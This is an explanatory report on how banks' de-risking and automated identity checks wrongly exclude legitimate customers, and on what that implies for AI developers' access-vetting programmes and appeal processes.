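A bank first checks who the customer is. A person gives a name, address and date of birth and shows a government document, and the bank checks the name against sanctions lists, mostly with software. A company must prove that it exists, supply its by-laws and registered address, and identify its beneficial owner, the real person behind it, usually with a verified copy of a passport. Ownership is hardest to establish for shell companies, which have no real business and can cost only a few hundred dollars to set up online. If the bank knows only the shell company's name, nobody can trace the money to a person.

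Next the bank rates the customer's risk, based on details such as their country, line of business and expected payments. The FATF's "risk-based approach" means a riskier customer should face more questions, with refusal as a last resort. *Behavioral Institutionalism* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2021) gives the example of someone who arrives at a branch with a suitcase of cash. Opening an account this way is legal, but the bank should ask for more proof of identity, find out where the money came from and report the visit to the authorities.

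Once the account is open, the bank keeps checking whether the payments fit what the customer said. If they look suspicious, the bank must report them and generally may not tell the customer. It can also close the account. An honest customer may therefore never learn which payment looked suspicious, and so can't produce the invoice that would have explained it.

### Why it is cheapest to drop everyone

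In 2014 the French bank BNP Paribas agreed to pay almost $9 billion for breaking US sanctions. According to the South China Morning Post's *Financial Stability Board chronicles the demise of correspondent banking*, penalties like this drove many large banks to drop thousands of clients across entire markets. Standard Chartered, for example, told thousands of small businesses in the United Arab Emirates that it would close their accounts within a month.

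An invented example shows why a bank might do this even if it thinks nearly all the clients are honest. Suppose it serves 200 money-transfer firms. Each firm brings in $5,000 a year and costs $3,000 a year to check. Each year there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that one of them launders money and the bank has to pay a $1 billion fine. Doubling the spending on checks would halve that chance.

| The bank's choice | Income | Cost of checks | Average cost of fines | Result |
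|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the firms, normal checks | $1.0 million | $0.6 million | $1.0 million | –$0.6 million |
| Keep the firms, double checks | $1.0 million | $1.2 million | $0.5 million | –$0.7 million |
| Drop all 200 firms | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The bank does best by dropping every firm and worst by checking them carefully. If each firm's service is worth $50,000 a year to the families who use it, dropping all the firms costs those families $10 million a year, and the bank loses none of it. In the earlier decision rule, the bank bears the harm from a wrong admission but receives almost none of the benefit of a right one.

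Regulators could change the bank's choice in two ways. They could charge it $5,000 for each firm it dropped without an individual assessment. Dropping all 200 would then cost $1 million, which is more than keeping them would cost. Or they could cut the fine to $100 million for a bank that had made the proper checks. Fines would then cost $0.1 million on average, and the bank would make $0.3 million a year by keeping the firms.

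### Who lost access

**Banks in small and poor countries.** A bank in Samoa that needs to send US dollars usually does so through an account with a larger bank abroad, called its correspondent. The correspondent doesn't deal with the Samoan bank's customers, so it has to rely on the Samoan bank's checks. *On the global retreat of correspondent banks* (Rice and von Peter, 2020) measured these links using data on messages sent between banks through SWIFT, the main international payment network. The number of active correspondents fell by 20% between 2011 and 2018, although the value of payments rose.

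The table adds figures for eastern Africa from The Banker (2023), for the Pacific from the World Bank's *Safeguarding Financial Lifelines in the Pacific* (2025), and for two Pacific countries from Trade Finance Global.

| Place | Period | Fall in correspondent links |
|---|---|---|
| World | 2011–2018 | 20% |
| Northern America | 2011–2018 | about 12% |
| Latin America | 2011–2018 | about 30% |
| Eastern Africa | 2011–2022 | 38% |
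| Pacific islands | 2011 to about 2024 | 60% |
| Kiribati | 2011–2022 | 40.7% |
| Cook Islands | 2011–2022 | 77.5% |

These periods differ in length, but the Pacific's loss was about double the world average over the same years, according to the World Bank. Nauru was due to lose its only remaining link in 2025, when the Australian bank Bendigo planned to leave. Commonwealth Bank, Australia's largest, agreed to take over as part of a wider deal between the governments of Australia and Nauru.

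Losing a link does not necessarily mean that customers are rejected. Rice and von Peter found that few countries lost access completely and most could still send payments through a longer chain of banks. But Smets (2025) explains in *Cross-border payments* that each bank in the chain repeats the compliance checks, which adds cost and delay. Sending $200 abroad cost an average of 6.5%, or $13, in early 2025, while a fast domestic payment typically costs much less than 1%. Some of the difference comes from currency conversion and would exist without any vetting.

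A 2015 World Bank study found that the burden fell hardest on money-transfer firms and small economies, according to NevisPages' *Banked but for How Long*. Somalia depends on these firms more than most countries, because money from relatives abroad makes up about a quarter of its economy. The firms collect cash in cities such as London and Minneapolis and pay it out through local agents, but they need a bank account to move the money between countries.

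In 2013 Barclays told many of the money-transfer firms it served in Britain that it would close their accounts. Dahabshiil, the largest firm serving Somalia, went to the High Court and won a temporary order to keep its account open. A small firm would have struggled to pay for a court case. In 2015 Merchants Bank of California, which handled much of the money going from the United States to Somalia, closed the accounts of its Somali money-transfer firms. When firms like these close, some senders turn to couriers or unregulated dealers, whose payments are harder for the police to trace, so dropping honest firms can make money laundering easier.

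**Charities that work abroad.** The Charity & Security Network's *Financial Access for U.S. Nonprofits* (2017) surveyed American charities working in other countries and found that two thirds had trouble with banks. Devex's *De-risking is causing significant banking problems for two-thirds of US nonprofits* gives the main problems:

- 37% had delayed transfers
- 33% had higher fees
- 10% had a bank refuse to open an account
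- 6% had a bank close an account

At most 16% of the charities had an account refused or closed, and that assumes no charity was in both of the last two groups. Counting only these cases would miss most of the charities with problems, much as counting only denials understates the trouble exporters have with licences. Smaller organisations had more difficulty, and 15% of all the charities had problems constantly or regularly, according to Business Recorder.

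The network represents charities, and some of the delays were presumably reasonable checks on payments to war zones. A refused or closed account is harder to explain as a routine check. American rules also affect charities elsewhere. Eckert (2018), who did the research for the survey report, told Congress that because the dollar is dominant, US policy sets the terms for other countries wherever a transaction takes place.

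### Fear of fines or lack of profit?

In a survey that Rice and von Peter cite, about 40% of banks gave a change of strategy as a reason for ending relationships. About a third said the relationships were no longer profitable, whether because of the required checks or for other economic reasons, and 22% cited compliance or reputation.

These answers do not separate the two explanations. If a link earns $30,000 a year and costs $50,000 to check, a bank can truthfully call it unprofitable, but it would have kept the link if checking were free. A better test of whether vetting caused the loss is whether the bank would have left even without the cost of checks and the risk of fines.

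Rice and von Peter come closer to answering this by comparing countries. The FATF publishes a short list of high-risk countries and a longer "grey list" of countries that are under increased monitoring and have agreed to fix weaknesses in their controls. The average country in the analysis lost about 24% of its correspondents between 2012 and 2018. Countries the FATF repeatedly designated as high-risk lost around 20 percentage points more. A short time under monitoring had little or no effect.

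The analysis controlled for economic growth and trade, both of which helped countries keep their links. Market size made little difference. If banks had left only because there was too little business, we would expect market size to matter more and the FATF's designations to matter less. But Rice and von Peter call the analysis preliminary, and one result fits poorly with a simple fear of fines. Countries under US sanctions for longer did not lose more links as a result, and some, such as South Sudan, gained them.

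Banks may also have been right to leave some of these countries, since weak controls do make laundering easier. But the FATF's national grades seem to be a poor guide to how careful a particular firm is. Allred, Findley and colleagues (2017), in *Anonymous shell companies*, compared three of the FATF's grades for each country with how often company-formation agents there asked for proper identification. Two of the grades did not predict the agents' behaviour, and the third explained less than 4% of the variation. The comparison did not cover banks.

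In the Pacific, lack of profit seems to have mattered more. A World Bank study of the region found that banks left more because the markets were too small than because of compliance or perceived risk. Much of the cost of vetting a foreign bank is the same whether it sends many payments or few. If that cost is $50,000 a year, it adds 50 cents per payment for a bank that sends 100,000 payments a year and $50 per payment for one that sends 1,000. A worldwide comparison could easily fail to show this effect, because few countries are as small as Tuvalu.

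Fear of fines and lack of profit need different remedies. Lower fines might bring banks back to a large country with a bad rating, but they would do little for Tuvalu, where even a bank that didn't fear fines could lose money on the checks.

### Do screeners check risky customers more carefully?

Large fines might be justified if they made screeners check risky customers more carefully. Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested whether screeners do this, first with agents who sell shell companies and later with banks.

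For *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as 21 invented consultants and sent 7,466 emails to 3,773 agents in 182 countries. Each email said the sender wanted a company and asked what documents the agent would need. Some of the invented customers were low-risk and came from countries such as Norway or New Zealand. Others worked in government procurement in very corrupt countries, or had profiles that suggested terrorist financing. The researchers assigned the emails to agents at random, so differences in the replies should reflect the customer's profile.

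The table uses their counts for the international part of the study. The last four columns are shares of the agents who replied.

| Customer's profile | No reply | Refused | Asked for certified ID | Asked for weaker ID | Asked for no ID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 45% | 20% | 34% | 30% | 16% |
| Corruption risk | 54% | 18% | 33% | 30% | 19% |
| Terrorism risk | 58% | 24% | 37% | 26% | 13% |

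The agents ignored risky customers more often, but when they replied to a customer with a corruption risk, they were no more likely to ask for certified identification. An honest procurement consultant from a corrupt country would get fewer replies, and a corrupt one could get around this by sending more emails. On average, a low-risk customer needed 11.5 emails to get an offer that required no identification. A customer with a corruption risk needed 11.3, and one with a terrorism risk needed 18.5.

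Most of the agents who didn't reply weren't reacting to risk, since 91% of them also ignored a later, harmless question. But general unresponsiveness doesn't explain why the risky profiles got fewer replies, because each profile went to a similar mix of agents.

Compliance was weakest in developed countries, where a customer had to send about 8 emails to find an agent who asked for no identification, compared with 12 in developing countries and 25 in tax havens. In the separate American part of the study, 41.5% of the agents who replied asked for no identification, compared with 16.5% internationally. American incorporation services were laxer than agents in any other country except Kenya.

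Allred and colleagues used a stricter measure, the share of replies that led to neither a request for certified identification nor a refusal. By this measure developing countries did worst, at 56%, followed by the rich countries of the OECD at 51% and tax havens at 36%. Tax havens did best on both measures, possibly because they depend on this business and international bodies had pressed them hard. A screener who treated an agent's offshore address as a sign of carelessness would often have been wrong. Yet Rice and von Peter found that offshore centres lost more correspondent links than other places, while Northern America lost the fewest of any region.

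The researchers repeated the study in 2020 and 2021, and *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) compares the results. Refusals rose from 10.5% to 14.5% of emails, but requests for certified identification fell from 9.7% to 5.6%. Offers that required no identification rose slightly, from 8.7% to 10%. The two rounds approached different sets of agents, so the differences may not reflect a change in behaviour, but there is no sign that a decade of new rules had made agents check more carefully.

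For the bank study, the researchers set up real companies and asked roughly 5,000 banks for accounts, approaching each bank three times. ICIJ's *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021) describes the companies, which came from places including Britain, Delaware, the British Virgin Islands, Bangladesh and Papua New Guinea. A trust and a company still being set up in Pakistan signalled a risk of terrorist financing. The researchers wanted the accounts and had no criminal purpose, so a refusal was a wrongful rejection unless the email said the owner would not reveal his identity, which gave the bank good reason to refuse.

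*Banking bad?* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2024) reports that banks distinguished only slightly, if at all, between high-risk and low-risk companies. According to the more detailed 2021 draft, banks replied to only 22.7% of the approaches. The link to Pakistan and the demand for secrecy both led to more silence and more refusals, but neither made banks more likely to ask for proof of who owned the company. Banks responded to the most obvious risks by turning the customer away, although the rules called for closer checks. Companies from Australia and New Zealand got more replies than those from anywhere else, including Britain and the United States.

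Banks also showed no clear difference in how they treated a company with $500,000 of business and one with $30 million. This counts against the argument that banks weigh profits against fines, since a bank that did so should have been keener on the larger company. Findley and colleagues suggest that staff follow fixed routines for opening accounts, which leave little room to weigh either risk or reward.

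Banks may also have doubted a stranger who claimed by email to have $30 million of business. Both explanations could be partly true. Head offices may compare profits with fines to decide which countries and industries to leave, and branch staff may then follow a checklist. The experiment tested only how banks answer new customers, so it doesn't show how they chose which existing clients to drop.

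### Attempts at repair

In April 2023, the US Treasury published a strategy on de-risking that Congress had requested. It found that de-risking most often affected smaller money-transfer firms, charities working in dangerous places and foreign banks that sent few payments. It identified profitability as the main reason, while acknowledging that compliance costs affect profits. The strategy recommended more consistent supervision, better training for bank examiners and longer notice before a bank closes an account. These were mostly recommendations, and banks still faced penalties for accepting the wrong customer but not for rejecting a legitimate one.

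The FATF has changed its standards to discourage excessive checking. In 2023 it told countries to apply only focused and proportionate measures to charities. In February 2025 it required countries to allow and encourage simpler checks where the risk is lower. It has also changed how it chooses countries for closer review, so that the poorest are less likely to end up on its lists. These changes could help a great deal if national supervisors follow them. But a bank has little reason to ask fewer questions until it trusts that its own supervisor won't punish it for that.

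President Trump's executive order of August 2025 was the first of these measures to threaten banks with penalties for turning people away. It told regulators to find banks that had refused or dropped customers because of their political or religious beliefs or their lawful business, and to take action against those banks, such as fines. It also told regulators to stop citing "reputation risk" when criticising a bank's choice of customers. That December one regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, said that the nine largest national banks had all restricted services to some lawful industries between 2020 and 2023.

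The order gives less help to the groups that de-risking has hit hardest. A bank that drops a Somali money-transfer firm can say it was worried about laundering rather than that it disliked the firm's business. A regulator would then have to show that the worry was unreasonable for that firm, which is difficult because nobody can observe what the firm would have done if it had kept its account.

Britain has concentrated on making banks explain why they close accounts. Since April 2026, banks have generally had to give a specific reason and 90 days' notice, up from two months, before closing an account under a new contract. The change followed a public row in 2023, when the private bank Coutts closed the account of the politician Nigel Farage. A customer who knows the reason can correct a mistake or complain to the Financial Ombudsman. But the rules have exceptions, including for suspected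 serious crime, so an honest customer whom a bank suspects of laundering may still get no explanation. The rules also don't help people whom a bank refuses to take on as customers.

Pacific governments have focused on the cost of checks. Eight countries are taking part in a $77 million World Bank project that includes emergency support and a study of a shared payments system. Tuvalu and Kiribati may send too few payments to interest an international bank, but together with Fiji, Samoa and others they might send enough. Researchers at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, are also testing Mandala, a system in which one bank makes the checks and the others in the payment chain verify proof that it did. They have tried it for sanctions and for limits on moving capital, and plan to test other checks.

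The results so far are modest. Trade Treasury Payments' *Engineering resilience* (2026) reports that the worldwide decline in correspondent banking has slowed, but that payments increasingly go through a few large banks. *Pacific financial system under threat as banking links shrink, Forum report warns* (Ligaiula, April 2026) reported that the Pacific's links were still close to a critical level. Most of the reforms are too recent to be judged fairly by these reports.

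### Do AI developers face the same incentives?

The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models created a more extreme version of the imbalance that banks face. Normally, though, AI developers have more reason than banks to let people in. They have not faced fines as large as BNP Paribas's for approving a customer who turned out to be an attacker, although they have reason to fear bad publicity, lawsuits and new restrictions. They also compete for customers, some of whom can switch to a rival or download an open-weight model. OpenAI subsidises access for local governments and water utilities, many of them small customers that a bank might have dropped as unprofitable.

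This commercial motive is weaker for access programmes than for ordinary subscriptions, because a rejected applicant can usually keep using the standard model. Suppose an individual pays $240 a year and a manual review of a doubtful application costs $100. If one in three wrongly rejected applicants would cancel, each wrongful rejection costs the developer an average of $80 in the first year, which is less than the cost of the review. For a company that spends $1 million a year, the average loss is about $333,000. The developer therefore has a much stronger commercial reason to avoid wrongly rejecting large companies than to avoid wrongly rejecting independent researchers.

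The cost of checks could also lead developers to exclude small countries, as it led banks to leave the Pacific. Suppose it costs $50,000 to learn how a country's business registers and professional certificates work. That is $10 per applicant if 5,000 people apply, but $5,000 per applicant if only 10 do. A developer might reasonably decide not to offer the programme in a country with 10 applicants, even if it did not think anyone there was dangerous. OpenAI's help page does not say whether Daybreak is unavailable in some regions because of risk, law or cost.

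Future laws could make developers' position more like that of banks. If a law made a developer pay for any harm done by an approved user, however careful its checks had been, the developer would have a strong reason to turn away whole groups of applicants. A law could instead protect developers who made specified checks, which would make honest applicants with few records less of a financial risk. But developers might then do only the checks the law listed, much as banks and agents have tended to follow routines instead of looking harder at the riskiest customers.

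## Can automated identity checks read everyone equally well?

Before OpenAI considers an individual for Daybreak, software has to confirm that the applicant is the person on an identity document. Banks and government agencies run similar checks on people they never meet. The applicant photographs the document with a phone and takes a selfie. The software reads the document, looks for signs of forgery, compares the two faces and tests whether the selfie shows a live person instead of a printed photo or a mask. A screener may also search for the applicant's name on sanctions lists and other watchlists. A legitimate applicant has to pass every step, and some are unable to start the first one.

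### People who cannot start

About 800 million people have no official proof of identity, according to Biometric Update's *New World Bank data shows 800M people worldwide still lack legal identity*. The World Bank's estimate was 850 million in 2021. More than half of those were children whose births were unregistered, and most lived in poorer countries in sub-Saharan Africa and South Asia, according to the World Bank's *Global Dataset*. Adults in low-income countries most often blamed the paperwork required for an ID (46%), the distance to a registration point (44%) and the cost (40%).

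Few of these people are likely to apply for a cybersecurity programme. AI developers will more often encounter people whose ID is hard to check remotely. In the World Bank's 2021 edition, about 375 million people lived in countries that kept identity records mainly on paper, and at least 14 countries issued paper credentials. More than 3.3 billion people lived in countries with no official way to prove identity online. They can still photograph a card, but the result then depends on how well private software assesses the photo.

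An applicant with a valid document may also never get to show it. Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu (2026), in *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality*, describe AI agents they helped deploy to check applicants for an American consumer credit product. The product required two-factor authentication, so applicants needed both a working mobile number and a working email address. About one in nine had only one of them, typically because they had lost access to an old email account, and could not enter the automated pipeline. Of those who did enter, about one in five went to a human reviewer and waited up to a week, while the rest got an answer the same day.

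The company considered a separate route for people with only one contact channel but dropped it because a single channel was not secure enough and recovering lost accounts would have cost too much. The figures are rounded, cover one product, and come from confidential records. OpenAI's requirement for a physical security key could similarly exclude some Daybreak applicants.

### Reading the document

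The software first has to recognise the type of document, then check whether the layout, typefaces and security features are right for that type. If it hasn't learned the type, it may reject a genuine document. This is most likely to affect people with a newly redesigned card, a refugee's travel document or an ID from a small country. Passports are easier to check because they follow an international format, but many people don't have one.

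The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tested seven commercial products in the document round of its 2025 Remote Identity Validation Rally. Four rejected more genuine documents than DHS's threshold allowed, and five accepted too many fakes, according to Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*.

The lowest rejection rate for genuine documents was 0.6%, but that product accepted 13.8% of the fakes. Another rejected more than 97% of genuine documents and still accepted over 10% of the fakes, so its strictness added very little security. A product can do reasonably well on both measures. Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners* reports that Microblink's product accepted only 0.88% of the fakes and had the second-lowest rejection rate. The genuine documents in this test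 were American, and vendors have presumably had plenty of practice with those. Products that often reject genuine American licences are unlikely to do better with rarer documents.

### Matching the face

To compare two photographs, the software turns each face into a list of numbers, scores how similar the lists are and accepts the pair if the score is above a threshold. In a **false match**, it accepts photographs of two different people, which could let an impostor use a stolen passport. Wrongful rejections at this step come only from **false non-matches**, in which the software fails to match two photographs of the same person and rejects the passport's rightful holder.

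Some striking differences between regions are in false matches. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a presentation for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), shows results for an algorithm set to make about one false match in 33,000 comparisons. Among men aged 20 to 35, the rate ranged from 1 in 24,000 to 1 in 1,550 depending on where they were born. This 15-fold difference makes it easier to misuse a passport stolen from someone in the worst-affected region, but it does not mean that the software rejects people from that region more often.

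If the developer also searches for the selfie among many other faces, such as those of banned users, a false match could cause an honest applicant who resembles one of them to be refused. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* warns that such searches magnify the differences if the affected group is present among both the stored faces and the people being checked.

False non-matches depend heavily on the quality of the picture. NIST, which last updated its tables in March 2025, says poor photography alone can create a gap in error rates between groups. Dim light under-exposes dark skin, strong light can over-expose fair skin, and a camera at a fixed height catches very tall and very short people at an angle. Grother attributes most of the remaining errors in recent algorithms to very poor images, long-term ageing, children's faces and injuries. Older software is much worse. Two algorithms from 2014 failed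 to match photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart, while two from 2024 and 2025 matched them easily.

The DHS rally tested 16 face-matching products on 1,632 volunteers, according to Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones*. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* reports that ten met all the thresholds, but three failed to match more than half of the genuine pairs. One of the test's researchers thought configuration problems might explain some of the high failure rates. Some products had trouble finding and cropping the photograph on the document, before any faces were compared. For a couple of vendors, this failure was linked to demographic group, but most vendors had low failure rates for everyone.

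### Testing for a live person

Liveness tests can be active, asking the user to blink or turn their head, or passive, judging a picture the user has already taken. *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios* (Howard, Plesh and colleagues, 2026) tested nine commercial passive products on 634 volunteers, using three phones. The vendors had set their products to reject about 1% of real people. In two of the three conditions, staff guided the volunteers, and in the third, the volunteers had only on-screen instructions.

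| Conditions | Average share of real people rejected | Share for a typical product, from a statistical model | Products below 3% on every phone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office light, with staff help | 4% | 1.4% | 7 of 9 |
| Good light, no help | 8% | 2.8% | 4 of 9 |
| Near darkness, with staff help | 14% | 5.4% | 1 of 9 |

The averages are higher than the typical rates because a few products did very badly. The phone mattered almost as much as the vendor. In near darkness, one product rejected 66% of people using an iPhone 14 but 4% of the same people using a Samsung Galaxy S22. Without staff help, another rejected 21% on the Samsung and 5% on the iPhone. An applicant who fails can't know that a different phone would have worked. All three phones were fairly recent, expensive models, so the test can't show how people with cheap phones would fare.

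The DHS rally found similar variation. Only two of six active products and eight of 12 passive ones met its threshold for accepting real people, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*. Only one passive product met the threshold for catching attacks. Howard and colleagues warn that the owner of an unreliable product may loosen its settings to accept more real users, which would also let more attacks through, even in good light.

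### The whole check, tried at home

The US General Services Administration (GSA) ran the most useful test of the complete process. In *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification*, Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues (2024) analysed the results for 3,991 people who used their own phones to try code-named products from five vendors. For each product, they calculated how far a group's rejection rate could differ from the average by chance.

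| Product | Genuine people rejected | Range treated as equal | Groups outside the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marmot | 10.5% | 6.0–15.0% | None |
| Badger | 14.3% | 6.4–22.2% | None |
| Wombat | 14.6% | 9.7–19.5% | Asian Americans and Pacific Islanders (lower) |
| Dingo | 15.8% | 10.3–21.3% | Black participants; people with the darkest skin tones (both higher) |
| Hedgehog | 53.1% | 44.9–61.3% | None reported |

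Dingo rejected more than a fifth of Black participants. The study found no product that treated men and women, or different age groups, unequally by this measure.

However, a product could pass this test and still reject some groups more often than others. If Badger had rejected 22% of one group, compared with 14.3% overall, the two rates would still have counted as equal. Hedgehog, Wombat and Badger all came close to the upper limit for people with the darkest skin tones. Most of the products may have put these people at a modest disadvantage, but the group had only 576 participants, too few for the study to confirm it.

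The overall rates could be too low or too high. They leave out people who gave up partway, and those people may have found the technology hardest to use. But the participants never learned whether they had passed, so they had no reason to try again with a better photograph, as a real applicant might.

The code names also make it impossible to tell which companies did badly. Nextgov's *GSA testing finds variations in the accuracy of digital ID verification tech* (2024) reports that a GSA privacy document about the study named six vendors. Persona, which OpenAI uses, was not among them, so we can't assume its error rates are similar.

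### Names on a watchlist

A person on a sanctions list may spell their name in several ways, especially if its original form is in Arabic, Chinese or another script that has more than one system for writing it in Latin letters. Screeners therefore use fuzzy matching, which looks for names that are similar as well as identical. A simple method counts the letters someone would have to add, remove or change to turn one name into the other:

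similarity = 1 − (number of changes ÷ length of the longer name)

Suppose a list contains the invented name Yusuf Hamdan. The table compares it with the names of three applicants, counting the space as a character.

| Applicant | Changes | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Youssef Hamdan, the listed man using another spelling | 3 | 79% |
| Yusuf Hassan, an unrelated man | 2 | 83% |
| Yusuf Hamdani, another unrelated man | 1 | 92% |

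A name-match threshold of 90% wrongly flags Yusuf Hamdani and misses the man on the list. Lowering it to 78% catches the listed man but also flags everyone called Yusuf Hassan, a common name. Better software recognizes Yusuf and Youssef as spellings of the same name, but it still can't distinguish two people who share a name.

Extra information about the applicant helps much more. Suppose 10,000 adults share a listed name and their birth dates are spread evenly over 50 years. About 200 will have the listed person's year of birth, and on average fewer than one will have the exact date. Checking the date of birth works less well for people with no birth registration, because officials often write down 1 January when they don't know the date.

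The American credit agency TransUnion sold a service that checked only first and last names against the US Treasury's sanctions list, which produced many false matches, according to Midpage's *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021). In 2011 a car dealer in California told Sergio Ramirez that he could not buy on credit because he was on a "terrorist list". His name was similar but not identical to one on the list, the Los Angeles Times' *Supreme Court rules no right to sue for some wrongly labeled* (2021) reports. He and his wife still bought a car that day, but in her name only, according to the Federalist Society.

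Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people whose files carried the same kind of false alert. A jury awarded them about $60 million, and an appeals court cut this to $40 million. In 2021 the Supreme Court overturned the award, holding that only the 1,853 people whose reports TransUnion had given to other businesses had suffered a concrete harm and could sue. The other 6,332 had the same kind of error in their files, but they had not yet been refused a sale because of it.

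### How small failures add up

An applicant has to pass every step, so the chance of getting through is the product of the chances of passing each step. If each of five steps wrongly rejects 2% of legitimate applicants, together they reject 9.6% (1 − 0.98⁵). The next table compares two invented groups of equally honest applicants. A few of the rates for the second group come from the studies above, and the rest are guesses.

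| Step | Good phone, familiar document, rare name | Poor conditions, unfamiliar document, common name |
|---|---|---|
| Cannot start, such as for lack of a second contact channel | 1% | 11% |
| Document rejected | 2% | 10% |
| Face not matched | 0.5% | 2% |
| Liveness test failed | 1.4% | 5.4% |
| Wrongly flagged on a watchlist | 0.1% | 2% |
| **Fail at least one step** | **4.9%** | **27.2%** |

No single step rejects more than 11% of the second group, yet more than a quarter of that group fails overall. A vendor that tests only its own step could accurately report a small gap between the groups.

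The calculation assumes that failing one step doesn't make someone more likely to fail another. In practice a bad camera can spoil the document photo, the face match and the liveness test. The total share rejected would then be lower than 27.2%, but the same people would fail repeatedly.

Retries help only if the cause of the failure goes away. If 10% of legitimate applicants fail by chance, a second attempt reduces this to 1%. If half of those failures happen because the software does not support the applicant's document, about 5% of applicants will still fail however often they try. A genuine person can also pass one check and fail a later one by chance, which may explain why some Daybreak Blue members failed their second check.

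Laboratory tests of separate steps can make the whole process look better than it is. In the DHS rally, the best systems at each step wrongly rejected 0.6% of documents, failed to match less than 0.08% of faces and rejected less than 0.5% of live people. Together, these steps would wrongly reject about 1.2% of applicants, whereas the best complete product in the GSA study rejected 10.5%. The two tests used different products at different times, but people at home also have worse lighting, older phones and nobody to help them.

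### What a pass establishes

Even a perfect identity check shows only that the applicant is the person on the document, not what they intend to do. The Army scientist whom the FBI blamed for the anthrax letters would presumably have passed every step.

In the earlier example, 20 of the 10,000 applicants are malign. Suppose that half of those 20 use false papers, and the check catches nine of those ten. The other ten apply under their own names with genuine papers, as all the legitimate applicants do, and the check wrongly fails 10% of this group. It then rejects 10 malign applicants and 998 legitimate ones. The malign share of those admitted falls from 1 in 500 to about 1 in 900, but half of the malign applicants still get in.

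The check has other benefits, such as making it harder for a banned user to return under a new name. But 99% of the people it rejects in this example are legitimate, so a developer should treat a failed check as a reason to ask for another kind of proof, such as a video call, rather than as a sign of bad intent.

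## Can wrongful rejections be found and corrected in AI access programmes?

A wrongly rejected applicant can get the decision corrected only if they learn roughly what went wrong and can persuade someone to review it. Some older vetting regimes allow this, and a few publish how often reviews changed the result. AI developers offer less, but they could find many of their mistakes by reviewing a random sample of the people they reject, without waiting for complaints.

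### Appeals in older regimes

| Regime | What the rejected person learns | Result of challenges |
|---|---|---|
| US terrorist watchlist, December 2021 to September 2023 | Usually nothing, though people barred from flying may learn that they are listed and sometimes why | 88 of 268 listed people removed (33%) |
| US visas | The section of the law that the officer applied | No appeal |
| UN sanctions list for Al-Qaida and ISIL, up to September 2024 | A published summary of the reasons | 71 of 102 requests granted (70%) |
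| US select agents, 2023 and 2024 | Which legal bar applies | 1 of 7 appeals won (14%) |

The FBI manages the terrorist watchlist, which includes the No Fly List. Travellers who have trouble at an airport or border can write to a Department of Homeland Security redress programme. GAO's *Terrorist Watchlist* (2025) counted about 20,000 inquiries from US citizens and residents in under two years. Only 289 concerned the watchlist, and most of the others had causes such as random selection for extra screening. Of those 289 people, 21 were not on the list but had been mistaken for someone who was. The government removed 88 of the other 268, moved nine to a less restrictive category and made no change for 171.

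People denied boarding because of the No Fly List can ask the government to confirm that they are on it and, where possible, to give the reasons. They can then submit evidence and appeal to the head of the Transportation Security Administration (TSA). Nine people asked for this information in the same period. By the end of that period, the government had downgraded one of them, and the other eight cases were still open. One person appealed to the head of the TSA and stayed on the list.

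Going to court can take much longer. Yonas Fikre, the American citizen in the U.S. Supreme Court case *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), travelled from Oregon to Sudan on business in 2009 and learned from FBI agents at the US embassy that he could not fly home. The government took him off the No Fly List in 2016, while his lawsuit was under way, and argued that this ended the case. It promised not to relist him based on the information it then had. The court unanimously let the lawsuit continue, but some 15 years after the embassy meeting Fikre still had no ruling on whether the listing was lawful. The government had not disclosed what he had done to get on the list, according to the Federalist Society, so nobody could tell whether doing it again would put him back. Howe (2024), in *Supreme Court rules No Fly List dispute can go forward*, explains the court's worry that a defendant could otherwise stop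 the conduct, wait for the case to end and then resume. An appeals court revived a former airman's claim on the same ground in August 2025, as Law360's *Federal Bureau of Investigation, et al., Petitioners v. Yonas Fikre* reports.

American courts do not normally review a consular officer's decision to refuse a visa. If the refusal affects a citizen's constitutional rights, a court may ask whether the officer gave a legitimate reason, but it does not check whether the reason is true. In Department of State v. Muñoz (2024), an officer had refused a visa to the Salvadoran husband of an American citizen, citing only a section of the law about unlawful activity. The couple sued, and about three years after the refusal they learned that officials believed he belonged to a gang, which he denied. The Supreme Court held that his wife had no constitutional right that would let her challenge the decision.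 A student who is wrongly refused a visa can usually only pay to apply again.

The UN gives people on the sanctions list a more generous review. An independent Ombudsperson interviews the person, asks governments for information and recommends whether to remove the name. The rules allow about six months, with possible extensions. If the Ombudsperson recommends removal, the name comes off after 60 days unless every member of the sanctions committee agrees to keep it or a member has the question sent to the Security Council.

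The UN Office of the Ombudsperson (2021) reported that 62 of the 84 delisting requests completed by then, or 74%, had succeeded. Its later report (2024) put the total at 71 of 102, so only nine of the 18 requests completed between the two reports succeeded. The list may have become more accurate, or the people with the strongest cases may have applied first. The Ombudsperson also considers whether a listing is justified now, so someone who has left a terrorist group can succeed even if the original listing was correct.

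### Why appeals reveal so few mistakes

These success rates, from 14% to 70%, can't be used to rank the regimes by accuracy because the scope of review differs. A barred laboratory worker can only get a mistaken record corrected, while the UN's Ombudsperson looks at the whole case afresh.

A programme can reverse few of its rejections even when most of them were wrong. Suppose it rejects 2,000 people, 1,200 of them wrongly. If 5% of those 1,200 appeal and half of the appeals succeed, there will be 30 reversals. The programme could truthfully announce that it had reversed only 1.5% of its rejections, although 60% of them were mistakes.

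Reversals are also a biased sample of the mistakes, because the people who appeal tend to have money, documents and some idea of what went wrong. Suppose a programme wrongly rejects 100 people in a rich country, of whom 20 appeal and 15 win. In a poorer country it wrongly rejects 300, of whom 15 appeal and only three win, because the other 12 still lack the records they lacked the first time. Judging by reversals alone, someone would conclude that the programme made five times as many mistakes in the rich country, when it actually made a third as many there.

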